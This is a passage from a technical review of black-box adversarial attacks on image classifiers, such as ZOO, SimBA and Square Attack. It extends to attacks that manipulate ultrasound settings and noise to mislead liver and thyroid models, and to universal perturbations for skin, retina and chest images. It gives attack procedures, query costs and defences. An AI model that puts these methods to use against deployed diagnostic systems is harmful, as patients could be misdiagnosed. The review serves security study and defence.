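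When the service returns only the top classes, the attack starts from a photograph of the target class, because that class may not appear in the output for the original image. It alternates between pulling the photograph towards the original, as far as it can while keeping the target class in the list, and raising the target's probability. When the service returns only labels, the attack adds slight noise to 50 copies of the image and uses the share that keep the target label as a score. Each gradient estimate needs this score at 50 points, which takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries. This is why the median number of queries in the label-only setting ran into the millions.

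They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of labels of varying length, with confidence scores that did not sum to 1. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like the original picture of skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The L-infinity bound was 0.1, twice the one in the main experiments. The test shows that an attack can work through a commercial interface, but it covers one image, and they gave no query count.

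*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* later tested its attack, SimBA, against the same service on 50 images. SimBA was used to remove the three labels that the service had ranked highest, and it succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 calls. At the time, 5,000 calls cost $7.50, or $1.50 per 1,000 images.

### AutoZOOM

AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's loss and ADAM updates, and its version with bilinear enlargement searches the same 3,072 noise values. The main change is that it probes one random pattern per iteration until the attack first succeeds, so each of these iterations takes two queries instead of 256.

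Tu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mean squared error of this estimate. With few patterns, the bound is about four times the squared length of the gradient, whereas guessing zero for every slope would give an error equal to the squared length. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an accurate gradient, but the estimate still points downhill on average.

On 50 ImageNet photographs with random target classes, the bilinear version of AutoZOOM succeeded every time and averaged 14,229 queries, against 2.2 million for ZOO. AutoZOOM ran about 7,100 iterations and ZOO about 8,700, so almost all of the reduction comes from using fewer queries per iteration.

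A rough calculation suggests why the extra slopes helped ZOO so little. If each updated value moves by the full step of 0.002, ZOO changes 128 values by a combined L2 norm of 0.023, at a cosine of about 0.20. AutoZOOM changes all 3,072 by a combined norm of 0.111, at a cosine of about 0.018. Multiplying norm by cosine gives progress of 0.0046 for ZOO and 0.0020 for AutoZOOM, so AutoZOOM makes nearly half the progress with less than 1% of the queries. However, AutoZOOM's measured distortion at the first success was three times ZOO's. The attacker can then reduce this distortion by averaging more patterns per step, although the benefit levels off at four patterns.

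A second version replaces bilinear enlargement with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The attacker trains it in advance on other images, without querying the target, then uses the half that rebuilds images to turn a small code into full-size noise. This lowered the average number of queries on ImageNet only to 13,525.

Reducing the search dimension helps most with large images. It cut AutoZOOM's queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by at least 95% on ImageNet, where the full-size search did not succeed within 200,000 queries. NES succeeded in pixel space with far fewer queries, so that failure was due to AutoZOOM's settings rather than to searching in pixel space.

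Some of the published savings also depend on ZOO's settings. On CIFAR-10, the reported reduction of 98.98% compares AutoZOOM at the loss weight where it needs the fewest queries with ZOO at the weight where it needs the most. With the same weight for both, the average falls from 10,015 queries for ZOO to 259 for AutoZOOM, a reduction of 97.4%.

### SimBA: keep whatever lowers the score

SimBA tests small changes to the image instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed list, adds a small amount of it to the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the same amount, then moves on to another direction if that fails too. Suppose the correct class is tuberculosis and its probability is 0.4100. If adding a direction gives 0.4104 and subtracting it gives 0.4097, the attacker keeps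 the subtraction after two queries.

The directions on the list have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and the attacker never uses one twice. No step can therefore cancel an earlier one, and after T accepted steps of size ε the L2 norm of the perturbation is exactly ε√T (ignoring pixels that reach black or white). With the published step size of 0.2, 400 accepted steps produce a norm of 4. A larger step size reduces the number of queries but makes the change more visible.

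In the plain version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In SimBA-DCT, each direction is a wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of such patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad light and dark bands, and high-frequency waves are fine texture. The attack starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds more if those run out. For a sample ImageNet photograph, 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the score when added or subtracted, compared with only 73% of the single pixel values.

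In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, plain SimBA, which changes single pixels, averaged 1,665 queries with a median of 944. SimBA-DCT, which adds cosine waves instead, averaged 1,283 with a median of 582. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT lowered the median from 7,038 to 4,854 but raised the mean from 7,899 to 8,824, because broad patterns worked poorly on a few images. Plain SimBA succeeded on every image in the targeted attacks, and SimBA-DCT succeeded on 96.5%. On the small images of CIFAR-10, SimBA-DCT had no advantage, averaging 353 queries compared with 322 for plain SimBA.

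### Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA takes small steps and that the attacker cannot undo a bad one. Square Attack uses the full perturbation bound, ε, from the start. Its L-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by ε. In each later iteration, it picks a square at random and gives every channel in it a new sign, so that the pixels there differ from the original by either +ε or −ε. The attacker then queries the model once and restores the old square if the loss has not fallen.

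The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224×224 image, they measure 50×50 pixels and the last ones measure 3×3. Early queries set the coarse pattern and later ones refine it, much as they do in ZOO's staged enlargement.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and react strongly to blocks of pixels changed in the same direction. The L2 bound limits the combined change across all pixels, so the L2 version erases the change in one window and uses the freed amount in another. Across several ImageNet networks, the L-infinity version needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

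These attacks also differ in whether their probes survive rounding to an 8-bit file. AutoZOOM's published probes are far smaller than one grey level, so rounding would erase them, as it does ZOO's. NES adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a level, so rounding would erase the first probe at about 95% of the image's values. A SimBA-DCT step of 0.2, spread over a 224×224 channel, changes no pixel by more than 0.46 of a level, so all of its first probes would be lost and the attacker would need a larger step. Plain SimBA changes one value by 51 levels, and Square Attack at a bound of 0.05 changes each value by about 13, so both survive.

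### Comparing the counts

The table lists results from 2018 to 2020. Tu and colleagues measured the ZOO and AutoZOOM figures. The SimBA results are for ResNet-50 and the others for Inception v3.

| Attack | Scores needed | Search dimension | Size of the change | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, targeted | target class and strongest rival | 3,072 | penalised, no bound | mean 2,226,405 | 76% |
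| AutoZOOM (bilinear), targeted | target class and strongest rival | 3,072 | penalised, no bound | mean 14,229 | 100% |
| NES, targeted | target class | 268,203 | L-infinity at most 0.05 | median about 11,600 | 99.2% |
| SimBA, targeted | target class | 150,528 | mean L2 of 9.53 | mean 7,899 | 100% |
| SimBA-DCT, targeted | target class | lowest eighth of frequencies at first | mean L2 of 7.04 | mean 8,824 | 96.5% |
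| SimBA, untargeted | original class | 150,528 | mean L2 of 3.98 | mean 1,665 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT, untargeted | original class | lowest eighth of frequencies at first | mean L2 of 3.06 | mean 1,283 | 97.8% |
| Square Attack, untargeted | original class and strongest rival | 268,203 | L2 at most 5 | mean 1,100, successes only | 92.9% |

The rows in this table can't be ranked against each other because their goals, networks, averages and limits on the image change all differ. For example, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 97.8% of images in this table but failed on more than a third in the L2-bounded comparison described earlier.

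A comparison can also mislead when a paper reruns a competing attack with poor settings. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, NES with its default settings averaged 28,174 queries in untargeted attacks and 20,614 in targeted ones. Any targeted success is also an untargeted success, so untargeted attacks should not need more queries. The untargeted settings were probably poor, which exaggerates SimBA's 17-fold advantage in that comparison.

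### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The basic tools have changed little. In October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* still described the random-pattern estimator as widely used and keep-if-better search as common. Newer attacks are mostly designed to get more information from each query or to choose better places to search. For instance, BruSLe, which *Random Logit Scaling* counts among the state of the art, uses earlier queries to learn which few pixels are worth changing.

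Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, reduce the noise in the estimate by reusing old queries. Their method, ZoAR, stores the patterns and scores from the last few iterations and builds each new estimate from all of them. It also subtracts the average of the stored scores from each score, instead of subtracting the current image's score. If the stored scores are 0.4103 and 0.4098, the average is 0.41005, so their patterns get weights of +0.00025 and −0.00025.

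The drawback of reusing old probes is that they describe the slope around earlier versions of the image. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate targets the average of the (slightly smoothed) gradients at the last N images, not the gradient at the current one. A longer history makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date, and small steps limit how out of date it becomes.

In a test on a small network that classifies MNIST digits, ZoAR used two new probes per iteration and a history of six iterations. With one common update rule, it reduced the number of iterations before success from 6,530 to 1,100. The averaged comparison score without the history reduced it to 3,260. With a newer rule that already suppresses noise, ZoAR made a smaller reduction, from 2,330 to 856.

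These figures count iterations rather than queries. The standard estimator also queries the current image, so it makes three queries per iteration, a total of about 19,600. ZoAR can skip that query, but an attacker would still want it to check whether the attack has succeeded, which brings ZoAR's total to about 3,300 queries. In 2018, AutoZOOM averaged between 510 and 2,466 queries on MNIST, though on a different network and with a smaller search dimension. ZoAR's result shows that reusing queries improves the same basic estimator, but it is not the lowest query count reported for an attack on MNIST. The attack experiment did not include larger images.

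*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, August 2026) compared seven general-purpose optimisers, including a genetic algorithm and several forms of differential evolution. Such methods keep a population of candidate images, here 500, and combine or alter them over up to 500 rounds, so a full run can take 250,000 queries. "Large-scale" refers to the number of dimensions, up to 150,528, but the success rates move in steps of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests that only 77 and 20 images were tested.

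The perturbation bound mattered more than the choice of optimiser. At an L-infinity bound of 0.01, no method fooled the ImageNet network, a ResNet-18, on any picture. At 0.1 the best methods succeeded on 90% of pictures, and at 0.2 several reached 100%. The column labelled as queries almost certainly counts rounds of 500 queries up to the first success, because its entries are often exactly 1.0. If so, the genetic algorithm took about 2,250 queries (4.5 rounds) in the setting where it reached 90% at a bound of 0.1.

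At a bound of 0.2, differential evolution without a penalty on the size of the change succeeded on every ImageNet picture in the first round. That round consists of random noise, so the optimiser had not yet contributed anything. The bound allows changes of up to 51 grey levels, so these successes are weak evidence about subtle attacks. The comparison also leaves out NES, SimBA and Square Attack, so it cannot show whether population methods need fewer queries than those methods.

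Zarzecki and Arabas also ran a simple local search many times on the same pictures with different random seeds. The runs produced different successful changes, so one picture can have many separate adversarial versions, and an attacker needs to find only one.

Other recent work moves the search out of pixel space. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based attacks to the internal code of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. In a toy test, NES with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10% of runs, because each noise-removal step pulled the image back towards its original class. ATG, one of the paper's alternatives, succeeded in all 100 runs. On ImageNet-style pictures, the paper's attacks use 360 or 720 queries per image.

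## Two ultrasound attacks that search only a few parameters

The attacks described so far vary thousands of values, even after the attacker shrinks the search space. In ultrasound, an attacker can instead search the handful of settings that determine how the whole picture looks. One study used three such settings to change the output of a fatty liver classifier. Another used random noise with three or four adjustable settings to distort the outlines that a network draws around thyroid nodules.

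### Three settings behind a liver scan

An ultrasound scanner records echoes as radio-frequency data, and software turns the data into an image. Echoes from deep tissue arrive weaker, so the software amplifies them according to an attenuation coefficient, the number of decibels that sound loses per centimetre of tissue for each megahertz of frequency. The software then takes the logarithm of the echo strengths, clips the result at lower and upper thresholds, and maps the range between them to 256 grey levels.

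*Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (Byra, Styczynski and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change the attenuation coefficient and the two thresholds. Raising the coefficient brightens deep tissue more than shallow tissue. Moving the thresholds closer together narrows the dynamic range, which makes the picture more black-and-white, with clearer boundaries (*Skeletal Muscle Echo Intensity Values Differ Significantly across Ultrasound Parameter Settings*). A wider range makes the picture brighter and softer.

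Byra and colleagues attacked InceptionResNetV2, an ImageNet network they had retrained to give a single score for fatty liver, with a cut-off of 0.5. Their data were finished images from 178 patients and radio-frequency data from another 33, who were scanned on a different machine. All the patients were candidates for weight-loss surgery and were diagnosed by biopsy. The attack rebuilds the image from radio-frequency data for every query, so it could be run only on the group of 33. It used the 27 whom the network classified correctly.

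### The update rule and its cost

The search uses the same symmetric difference as ZOO, applied to settings instead of pixels. For the attenuation coefficient β and the classifier's loss J, the attacker computes

slope ≈ [J(β + 0.05) − J(β − 0.05)] / 0.1

β ← β + 0.05 · sign(slope)

The loss is the binary cross-entropy, which grows as the score moves away from the correct diagnosis, so the attacker tries to increase it. Suppose a patient has fatty liver, and the score is 0.77 with β slightly raised and 0.82 with β slightly lowered. The losses are −log 0.77 = 0.261 and −log 0.82 = 0.198. The slope is positive, so the attacker raises β by 0.05. The attacker updates the two thresholds in the same way, using their own probe and step sizes.

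| Setting | Start | Allowed range | Probe | Step | Steps from start to bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation coefficient, dB/(cm·MHz) | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Lower threshold, dB | 10 | 5 to 15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Upper threshold, dB | 55 | 50 to 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |

The paper gives no query counts, but these settings determine them fairly closely. Each step takes six queries, two for each of the three parameters, plus a seventh if the attacker checks whether the label has changed. All three parameters can reach their bounds in ten steps, so a full run takes about 60 to 70 queries, or more if a parameter reverses direction on the way.

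Successful attacks can take far fewer queries. In the one example that Byra and colleagues illustrate, the search ended with its three settings at 1.05, 11.5 and 54.5. The first two had each moved three steps. The third was one step below its start, which is consistent with three steps if one went up and two went down. Three steps take about 21 queries, whereas estimating a single gradient over the pixels of the same 299×299 grey image would take 178,802.

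The probes also still change the image after it is converted to 8 bits, unlike ZOO's. If the software spreads the 45 dB between the thresholds evenly over the grey scale, shifting the lower threshold by 0.1 dB moves the darkest pixels by 0.57 of a grey level, enough to change many of them after rounding. Probing the attenuation coefficient has a far larger effect on deep tissue. An echo from a depth of 10 cm has crossed 20 cm of tissue, so at the scanner's 2.5 MHz, changing the coefficient by 0.05 changes the echo's level by 2.5 dB, or about 14 grey levels.

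The loss formula includes the true diagnosis. An attacker who doesn't know it can get it from the network's first output, provided the network classifies the image correctly. The rule uses only the sign of the slope, so the attacker moves the settings in whichever direction pushes the score towards the other side of 0.5.

### Thirteen of 27

The attack changed the label in 13 of the 27 cases (48%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 31% to 66%. If every attempt used the full 70 queries, the total would be 1,890, or 145 per changed label. Every failed attack ended with the settings at their bounds and a score that had moved too little to change the label, so a larger query budget would not have helped unless the attacker also widened the ranges or searched them differently.

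The training and test data also overlap. Byra and colleagues trained the network on the 178 finished images and on pictures of the same 33 patients reconstructed at the starting settings, so the attack began from pictures the network had already seen. A network fitted to one particular look may be unusually easy to fool by changing that look, or it may be unusually confident about pictures it has learned. The result could therefore be too high or too low for new patients.

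Small changes to the three settings can also change the picture a great deal. In the illustrated example, the attenuation coefficient rose by 0.15, which adds 7.5 dB at a depth of 10 cm if the software compensates for the whole path and does not rescale the picture afterwards. This is a sixth of the display range, or about 42 grey levels, whereas an L-infinity bound of 0.05 allows 13. At the upper limit of the allowed range, the same tissue would brighten by about 113 levels. A doctor might take such a picture for an odd choice of settings rather than tampering.

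A more serious problem is that the attenuation coefficient is a sign of the disease, since fat weakens sound. *Ultrasound Attenuation Coefficient as a Biomarker of Hepatic Steatosis* calls it the cornerstone of current ultrasound assessment of liver fat. In *Ultrasound-Based Attenuation Imaging for the Non-Invasive Quantification of Liver Fat*, livers without fatty change averaged 0.58 dB/(cm·MHz) and severely fatty ones 0.83. The attacker can move the software's coefficient by 0.4 in either direction, more than the 0.25 difference between those groups.

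The software applies one fixed coefficient to every patient, so deep tissue in a fatty liver still looks darker than it should. Raising the coefficient, as the attack did in the illustrated case of fatty liver, cancels some of that darkening. The network's new classification may then be reasonable for the altered image, because the attack has removed some of the evidence of fatty liver. Radiologists' readings of the altered images would help settle this, but the study did not collect any.

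*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists the study among black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the network. But the attacker also needs the radio-frequency data and control of the reconstruction software. Someone uploading finished scans to a diagnostic service would have neither. They could imitate the effect by brightening deep tissue and adjusting the contrast, but could not restore echoes that the thresholds had already clipped.

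Similar changes occur without an attacker. Operators adjust overall and depth-specific gain until the contrast looks right, according to *The Use of Ultrasound Imaging in Continuous Blood Vessel Area and Velocity*. Byra and colleagues note that an ordinary change of scanner settings could cause the same errors and suggest training on images reconstructed in several ways.

### Thyroid nodules and the Dice score

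Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a segmentation model, not a classifier. The model returns a mask of the nodule and no diagnosis, so an attack has no label to change and can only make the mask worse. The study measures the damage with the Dice score, which compares the model's mask A with a radiologist's mask B:

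Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of pixels in A, and A ∩ B is the set of pixels that both masks contain. The score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. If each mask has 100 pixels and they share 76, the score is 152/200 = 0.76, the same as the model's average score before any attack.

Dietrich and McShannon trained the model, a standard segmentation network called a U-Net, from scratch on 140 nodules from a public Stanford collection. For each of 31 other nodules, they attacked the middle frame of the video clip at 256×256 pixels. Each query returned only the mask, with no probabilities. The budget was 500 queries per frame, in 50 rounds of ten.

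Their first attack imitates speckle, the grain that interfering echoes leave in every ultrasound picture. It locates the border of the predicted mask, generates smooth, grain-like noise and makes it strongest near that border. Three settings control the noise:

- the distance from the border at which it peaks (0 to 15 pixels);
- the width of the noisy band (3 to 30 pixels);
- its strength (0.03 to 0.20).

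The noise multiplies each pixel's brightness instead of adding to it. At full strength in the middle of the band, a pixel of brightness 0.5 typically changes by 0.10, and a black pixel stays black.

The second attack breaks the image into waves of different frequencies, shifts those in a middle band by random amounts and rebuilds the image. The attacker varies the band's lower and upper edges, the sharpness of those edges and the strength of the shift.

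The program tries random combinations of settings and keeps the one that lowers the Dice score most, without estimating gradients. Each try also draws new noise, so the search covers random noise patterns as well as the three or four settings. The tries are not fully independent, because masks from earlier queries can guide later ones. If they were, the best of 50 would rank on average in the top 2% of all possible tries, and the best of 500 in the top 0.2%. An attack with a much smaller budget might therefore do nearly as much damage, but the study reports results only at 500 queries.

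For comparison, Dietrich and McShannon ran SimBA, the keep-if-better attack described earlier, on single pixels with the same budget. The table gives averages over the 31 frames. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Attack | Dice before | Dice after | L2 norm of change | L-infinity norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | 0.76 | 0.47 | 5.9 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
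| Frequency | 0.76 | 0.65 | 5.0 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| SimBA | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.05 | above 0.99 |

The speckle attack made the model miss nodule tissue and mark healthy tissue as nodule. Its effect ranged from a fall of 0.04 in one frame to 0.78 in another. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels the model marks correctly, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 under the speckle attack, because most of each frame is background. The frequency attack mostly made the model miss nodule tissue. No radiologist judged whether the altered frames looked suspicious, and the study did not test whether the worse outlines would have changed any patient's treatment.

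### Why SimBA did so little

Dietrich and McShannon suggest that generic pixel changes may be much less effective than changes designed for ultrasound. Their comparison gives little support for this, because the two attacks altered the images by very different amounts. Each change that SimBA keeps moves one pixel by 0.05, so its L2 norm of 0.29 corresponds to (0.29/0.05)² ≈ 34 altered pixels out of 65,536. The speckle attack's norm was 20 times larger. To match it, SimBA would have had to keep about 13,900 changes, but it had only 500 queries. Even if every query had succeeded, its norm could not have exceeded 0.05 × √500 = 1.12.

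SimBA also lacked the continuous confidence scores that *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* assumes the model returns. The thyroid model returned only a mask, and the Dice score stays the same unless at least one pixel of the mask flips, which probably explains why SimBA kept so few changes. A rejected pixel uses two queries, so a run of 500 queries that keeps 34 changes must have tested roughly 250 to 270 pixels. It kept about one in eight, compared with the 73% that helped on the ImageNet photograph mentioned earlier.

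A generic attack designed for masks can do far more damage. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, tested one such attack, DLA, on street scenes. DLA covers the picture with thin horizontal or vertical stripes at the largest strength allowed and spends a fifth of its queries choosing among random stripe patterns. It then reverses the stripes in smaller and smaller blocks, keeping the reversals that help. With 50 queries, it cut the mean intersection-over-union of PSPNet, a segmentation network, from 77.83% to 2.14%. (This measure divides the area two masks share by the area they cover together and averages the result over the classes.) In the same study, adding noise with NES-style updates left the score at about 48%. SimBA's weak result therefore does not mean that all generic attacks are weak on masks, although street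 scenes with many classes differ greatly from a single grey nodule.

The speckle and frequency attacks allow a fairer comparison because their L2 norms were similar, at 5.9 and 5.0. The speckle attack lowered the Dice score by 0.29 and the frequency attack by 0.11, which is consistent with the idea that noise near the border does more harm than noise across the image. But the attacks also use different kinds of noise, so a more direct test would compare speckle near the border with equally strong speckle elsewhere.

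### An attacker without the radiologist's mask

The attack program scored each try by comparing the model's output with the radiologist's mask. A real attacker may not have that mask, and Dietrich and McShannon call their experiment an "oracle-assisted" test of the worst case. They suggest that an attacker could instead push the output as far as possible from the model's own first mask.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) used this substitute on everyday scenes. The attack chooses a few pixels, sets each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum, and counts the pixels in the image whose predicted class differs from the first prediction. Only the final evaluation uses the true masks. With a budget of about 1,000 queries and changes to 3.3% of the pixels, the attack lowered the mean intersection-over-union of one street-scene network from 0.798 to 0.101. A more resistant network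 fell from 0.780 to 0.481.

The substitute is less reliable when the first prediction is poor. In the earlier example, the model marks 100 pixels and 76 of them are correct. If the attack makes the model drop only the 24 wrong pixels, the Dice score against the first mask falls from 1 to 152/176 = 0.86, which the attacker sees as progress. But the score against the radiologist's mask rises from 0.76 to 0.86, so the attack has improved the outline. Attacks on the thyroid model would probably do less damage without the true mask, but the study did not measure how much less.

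### Filtering the picture before the model sees it

Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences that process the image without changing the trained model. The first makes five copies, randomly rescales and blurs each one, and averages the model's probabilities. The second applies one fixed blur and then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood. The third makes five copies with random shifts, blur, noise and brightness, then gives less weight to predictions that disagree with the majority.

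| Defence | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, frequency attack | Dice, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.7601 |
| Random rescaling and blur | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.7575 |
| Fixed blur and median filter | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.7570 |
| Weighted vote of five copies | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.7606 |

The fixed filter did best against speckle, recovering about 36% of the lost Dice score in a single pass through the model. The other two recovered 28% and 29%. All three improvements were statistically significant. None of the improvements against the frequency attack was significant, but those results are inconclusive because, with 31 frames, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed.

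Under the frequency attack, the fixed filter raised recall, the share of true nodule pixels that the model finds, from 0.68 to 0.75, close to the original 0.76. On unattacked frames, it also raised recall, from 0.76 to 0.81, but lowered precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct, from 0.81 to 0.76. The filter seems to make the model draw larger masks whether or not the image was attacked, so most of the recall gain under attack probably doesn't come from removing the attack.

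Dietrich and McShannon did not adapt their attack to the defences. They created each altered frame once, against the undefended model, and then passed it through the three defences. A real attacker querying a defended system would receive masks already affected by the defence, even without knowing the defence was there. The search would then favour noise that survives the defence, so the recovery figures are probably too optimistic for a system that is already defended when the attack begins.

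### Cheap searches and their ceiling

Experiments on everyday photographs help explain why searches over a few parameters finish so quickly and why they sometimes fail. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) varied only three numbers for each picture: its rotation (up to 30°) and its horizontal and vertical shifts (up to about 10% each). Trying ten random combinations per picture cut an ImageNet network's accuracy from 76% to 48%, and trying all 775 combinations in a 5 × 5 × 31 grid cut it to 31%.

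Following the gradient worked worse than guessing. Accuracy was still 63% after 200 steps, even though the attacker had the exact gradient. With so few parameters, the loss had many small peaks and flat areas where the search got stuck. A black-box attacker estimating the gradient with six queries per step would use 1,200 queries over the same 200 steps, more than the full grid takes.

The fatty liver attack also searches its three parameters by following slopes, so its 48% result may understate how effective changing those settings can be. An attacker could test all eight combinations of extreme settings with eight queries, or a grid of five values per setting with 125 queries. Byra and colleagues call their search method relatively simple and propose trying others.

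*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) describes an attack that searches four parameters of Perlin noise, a pattern generator from computer graphics. The attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the most promising values to try next. The table compares Bayesian optimisation with two other ways of choosing the values and with "bandits", a gradient-estimation attack that searches the whole image. All the attacks targeted Inception v3 with an L-infinity bound of 16 grey levels, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

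| Search | Limit per image | Mean queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise settings, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Noise settings, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Noise settings, estimated slopes | 100 | 19.8 | 71.7% |
| Noise settings, random choice | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Whole image, bandits | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Whole image, bandits | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
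| Whole image, bandits | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

With a small budget, the four-parameter search succeeded far more often than the search over the whole image. A larger budget barely improved the four-parameter search, and at 10,000 queries the whole-image search succeeded more often. Co and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the limited range of patterns that the noise generator can produce. If each failed attack is counted as using every query allowed, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 increases the mean from about 15 queries per image to 80 and the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. Each additional successful attack therefore takes about 5,400 extra queries.

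The rule from the previous section, q ≈ d · (r/s)², accounts for the low query counts, but it assumes that the smaller space contains a change of permitted size that fools the model. If it doesn't, the attack fails however many queries it makes. This could explain the 14 failed attacks in the fatty liver study, which had all reached the limits of their settings within perhaps 70 queries. The thyroid study fixed its budget at 500 queries in advance, so that figure doesn't show how many the attack needed.

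## One perturbation for many skin, retina and chest images

The attacks described so far start over with each image. An attacker can instead search for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to many images, including ones the attacker never submitted. The search may take millions of queries, but the attacker can then reuse the pattern on any number of patients. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) used queries to build one pattern for ten handwritten digits. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, applied the idea to skin, retina and chest images.

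### Testing each change on a whole set of images

Their method extends SimBA, the keep-if-better attack, from one image to a set. The attacker collects N images, notes the label that the model gives each of them, and starts with an empty pattern δ. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a wave pattern q at random from a fixed list.
2. Subtract a small amount of it, giving δ − εq, and shrink the result if it exceeds the size limit.
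3. Submit all N images with the new pattern and add up the model's confidence in their original labels.
4. Keep the new pattern if the sum has fallen. Otherwise, test δ + εq in the same way.

Suppose the set has three images, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A new pattern changes them to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55. The sum falls from 2.30 to 2.10, so the attacker keeps the pattern, although it raised the confidence for the second image. The search ends when the classifier's label has changed for every image, or after 5,000 iterations. In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps changes that raise the summed confidence in a chosen class.

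The attack takes its waves from the discrete cosine transform, as SimBA-DCT does, and uses only the lowest 28 of 299 frequencies. If that means 28 in each direction, there are 784 waves for a grey image and 2,352 for a colour one. A run of 5,000 iterations must then reuse waves, so the attacker can strengthen or undo earlier changes, which SimBA does not allow.

The published version, *Simple Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adds that the step size ε and the share of frequencies were chosen by grid search. Each setting in the grid needs its own trial run, and if an attacker tuned the method this way on the target, the queries from those runs would add to the attack's total.

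### Three tasks and the size limit

Koga and Takemoto attacked three standard networks, Inception v3, ResNet50 and VGG16, which had been pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on medical images. The skin task has seven classes, including melanoma and ordinary moles. The retinal task is to classify optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image the layers of the retina, as normal or as showing one of three kinds of disease. The chest task is to detect whether an image shows pneumonia.

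They capped the pattern's norm at 4% of the average image norm, or 8% for OCT. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, give those average norms, so the caps can be converted to grey levels. In the table, the L2 column shows the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and the L-infinity column the largest change to any value.

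| Task | Images in the search | Unseen images for testing | L2 cap, grey levels | L-infinity cap, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 2,015 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| Retinal OCT | 800 | 2,560 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Chest X-ray | 200 | 340 | 5.5 | 10 |

OCT images are mostly dark, so their L2 norm is small and capping the perturbation at 8% of it allows little change. Their brightest pixels are about as bright as those in the other images, so the L-infinity cap is the loosest of the three.

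### How many labels changed

The study reports the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. Unlike the usual attack success rate, it includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. The table gives the rates on unseen images, with the rate for a random pattern of the same size in brackets.

| Task and norm | Inception v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
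| Skin lesions, L2 | 78.8% (13.6%) | 71.9% (11.1%) | 76.6% (5.3%) |
| Skin lesions, L-infinity | 65.6% (10.2%) | 33.9% (8.6%) | 38.9% (3.6%) |
| Retinal OCT, L2 | 31.7% (1.6%) | 5.5% (1.3%) | 40.9% (0.7%) |
| Retinal OCT, L-infinity | 44.9% (3.3%) | 69.3% (4.3%) | 75.1% (2.0%) |
| Chest X-ray, L2 | 41.8% (2.1%) | 51.5% (5.9%) | 50.0% (1.8%) |
| Chest X-ray, L-infinity | 44.1% (2.6%) | 50.9% (6.2%) | 50.0% (2.4%) |

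The random controls matter most for skin lesions, where a random pattern alone changes up to 13.6% of labels. On Inception v3, the search still raises that share by 65 percentage points.

Its weakest result is 5.5%, for OCT on ResNet50 under the L2 norm. With access to the gradient and more images, Hirano and colleagues changed 71.2% of labels on the same type of network and task under an even smaller L2 cap of 6%. So an effective pattern probably existed within the 8% cap, but the hill climb did not find it or could not build it from coarse waves.

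### Why chest X-rays stop near 50%

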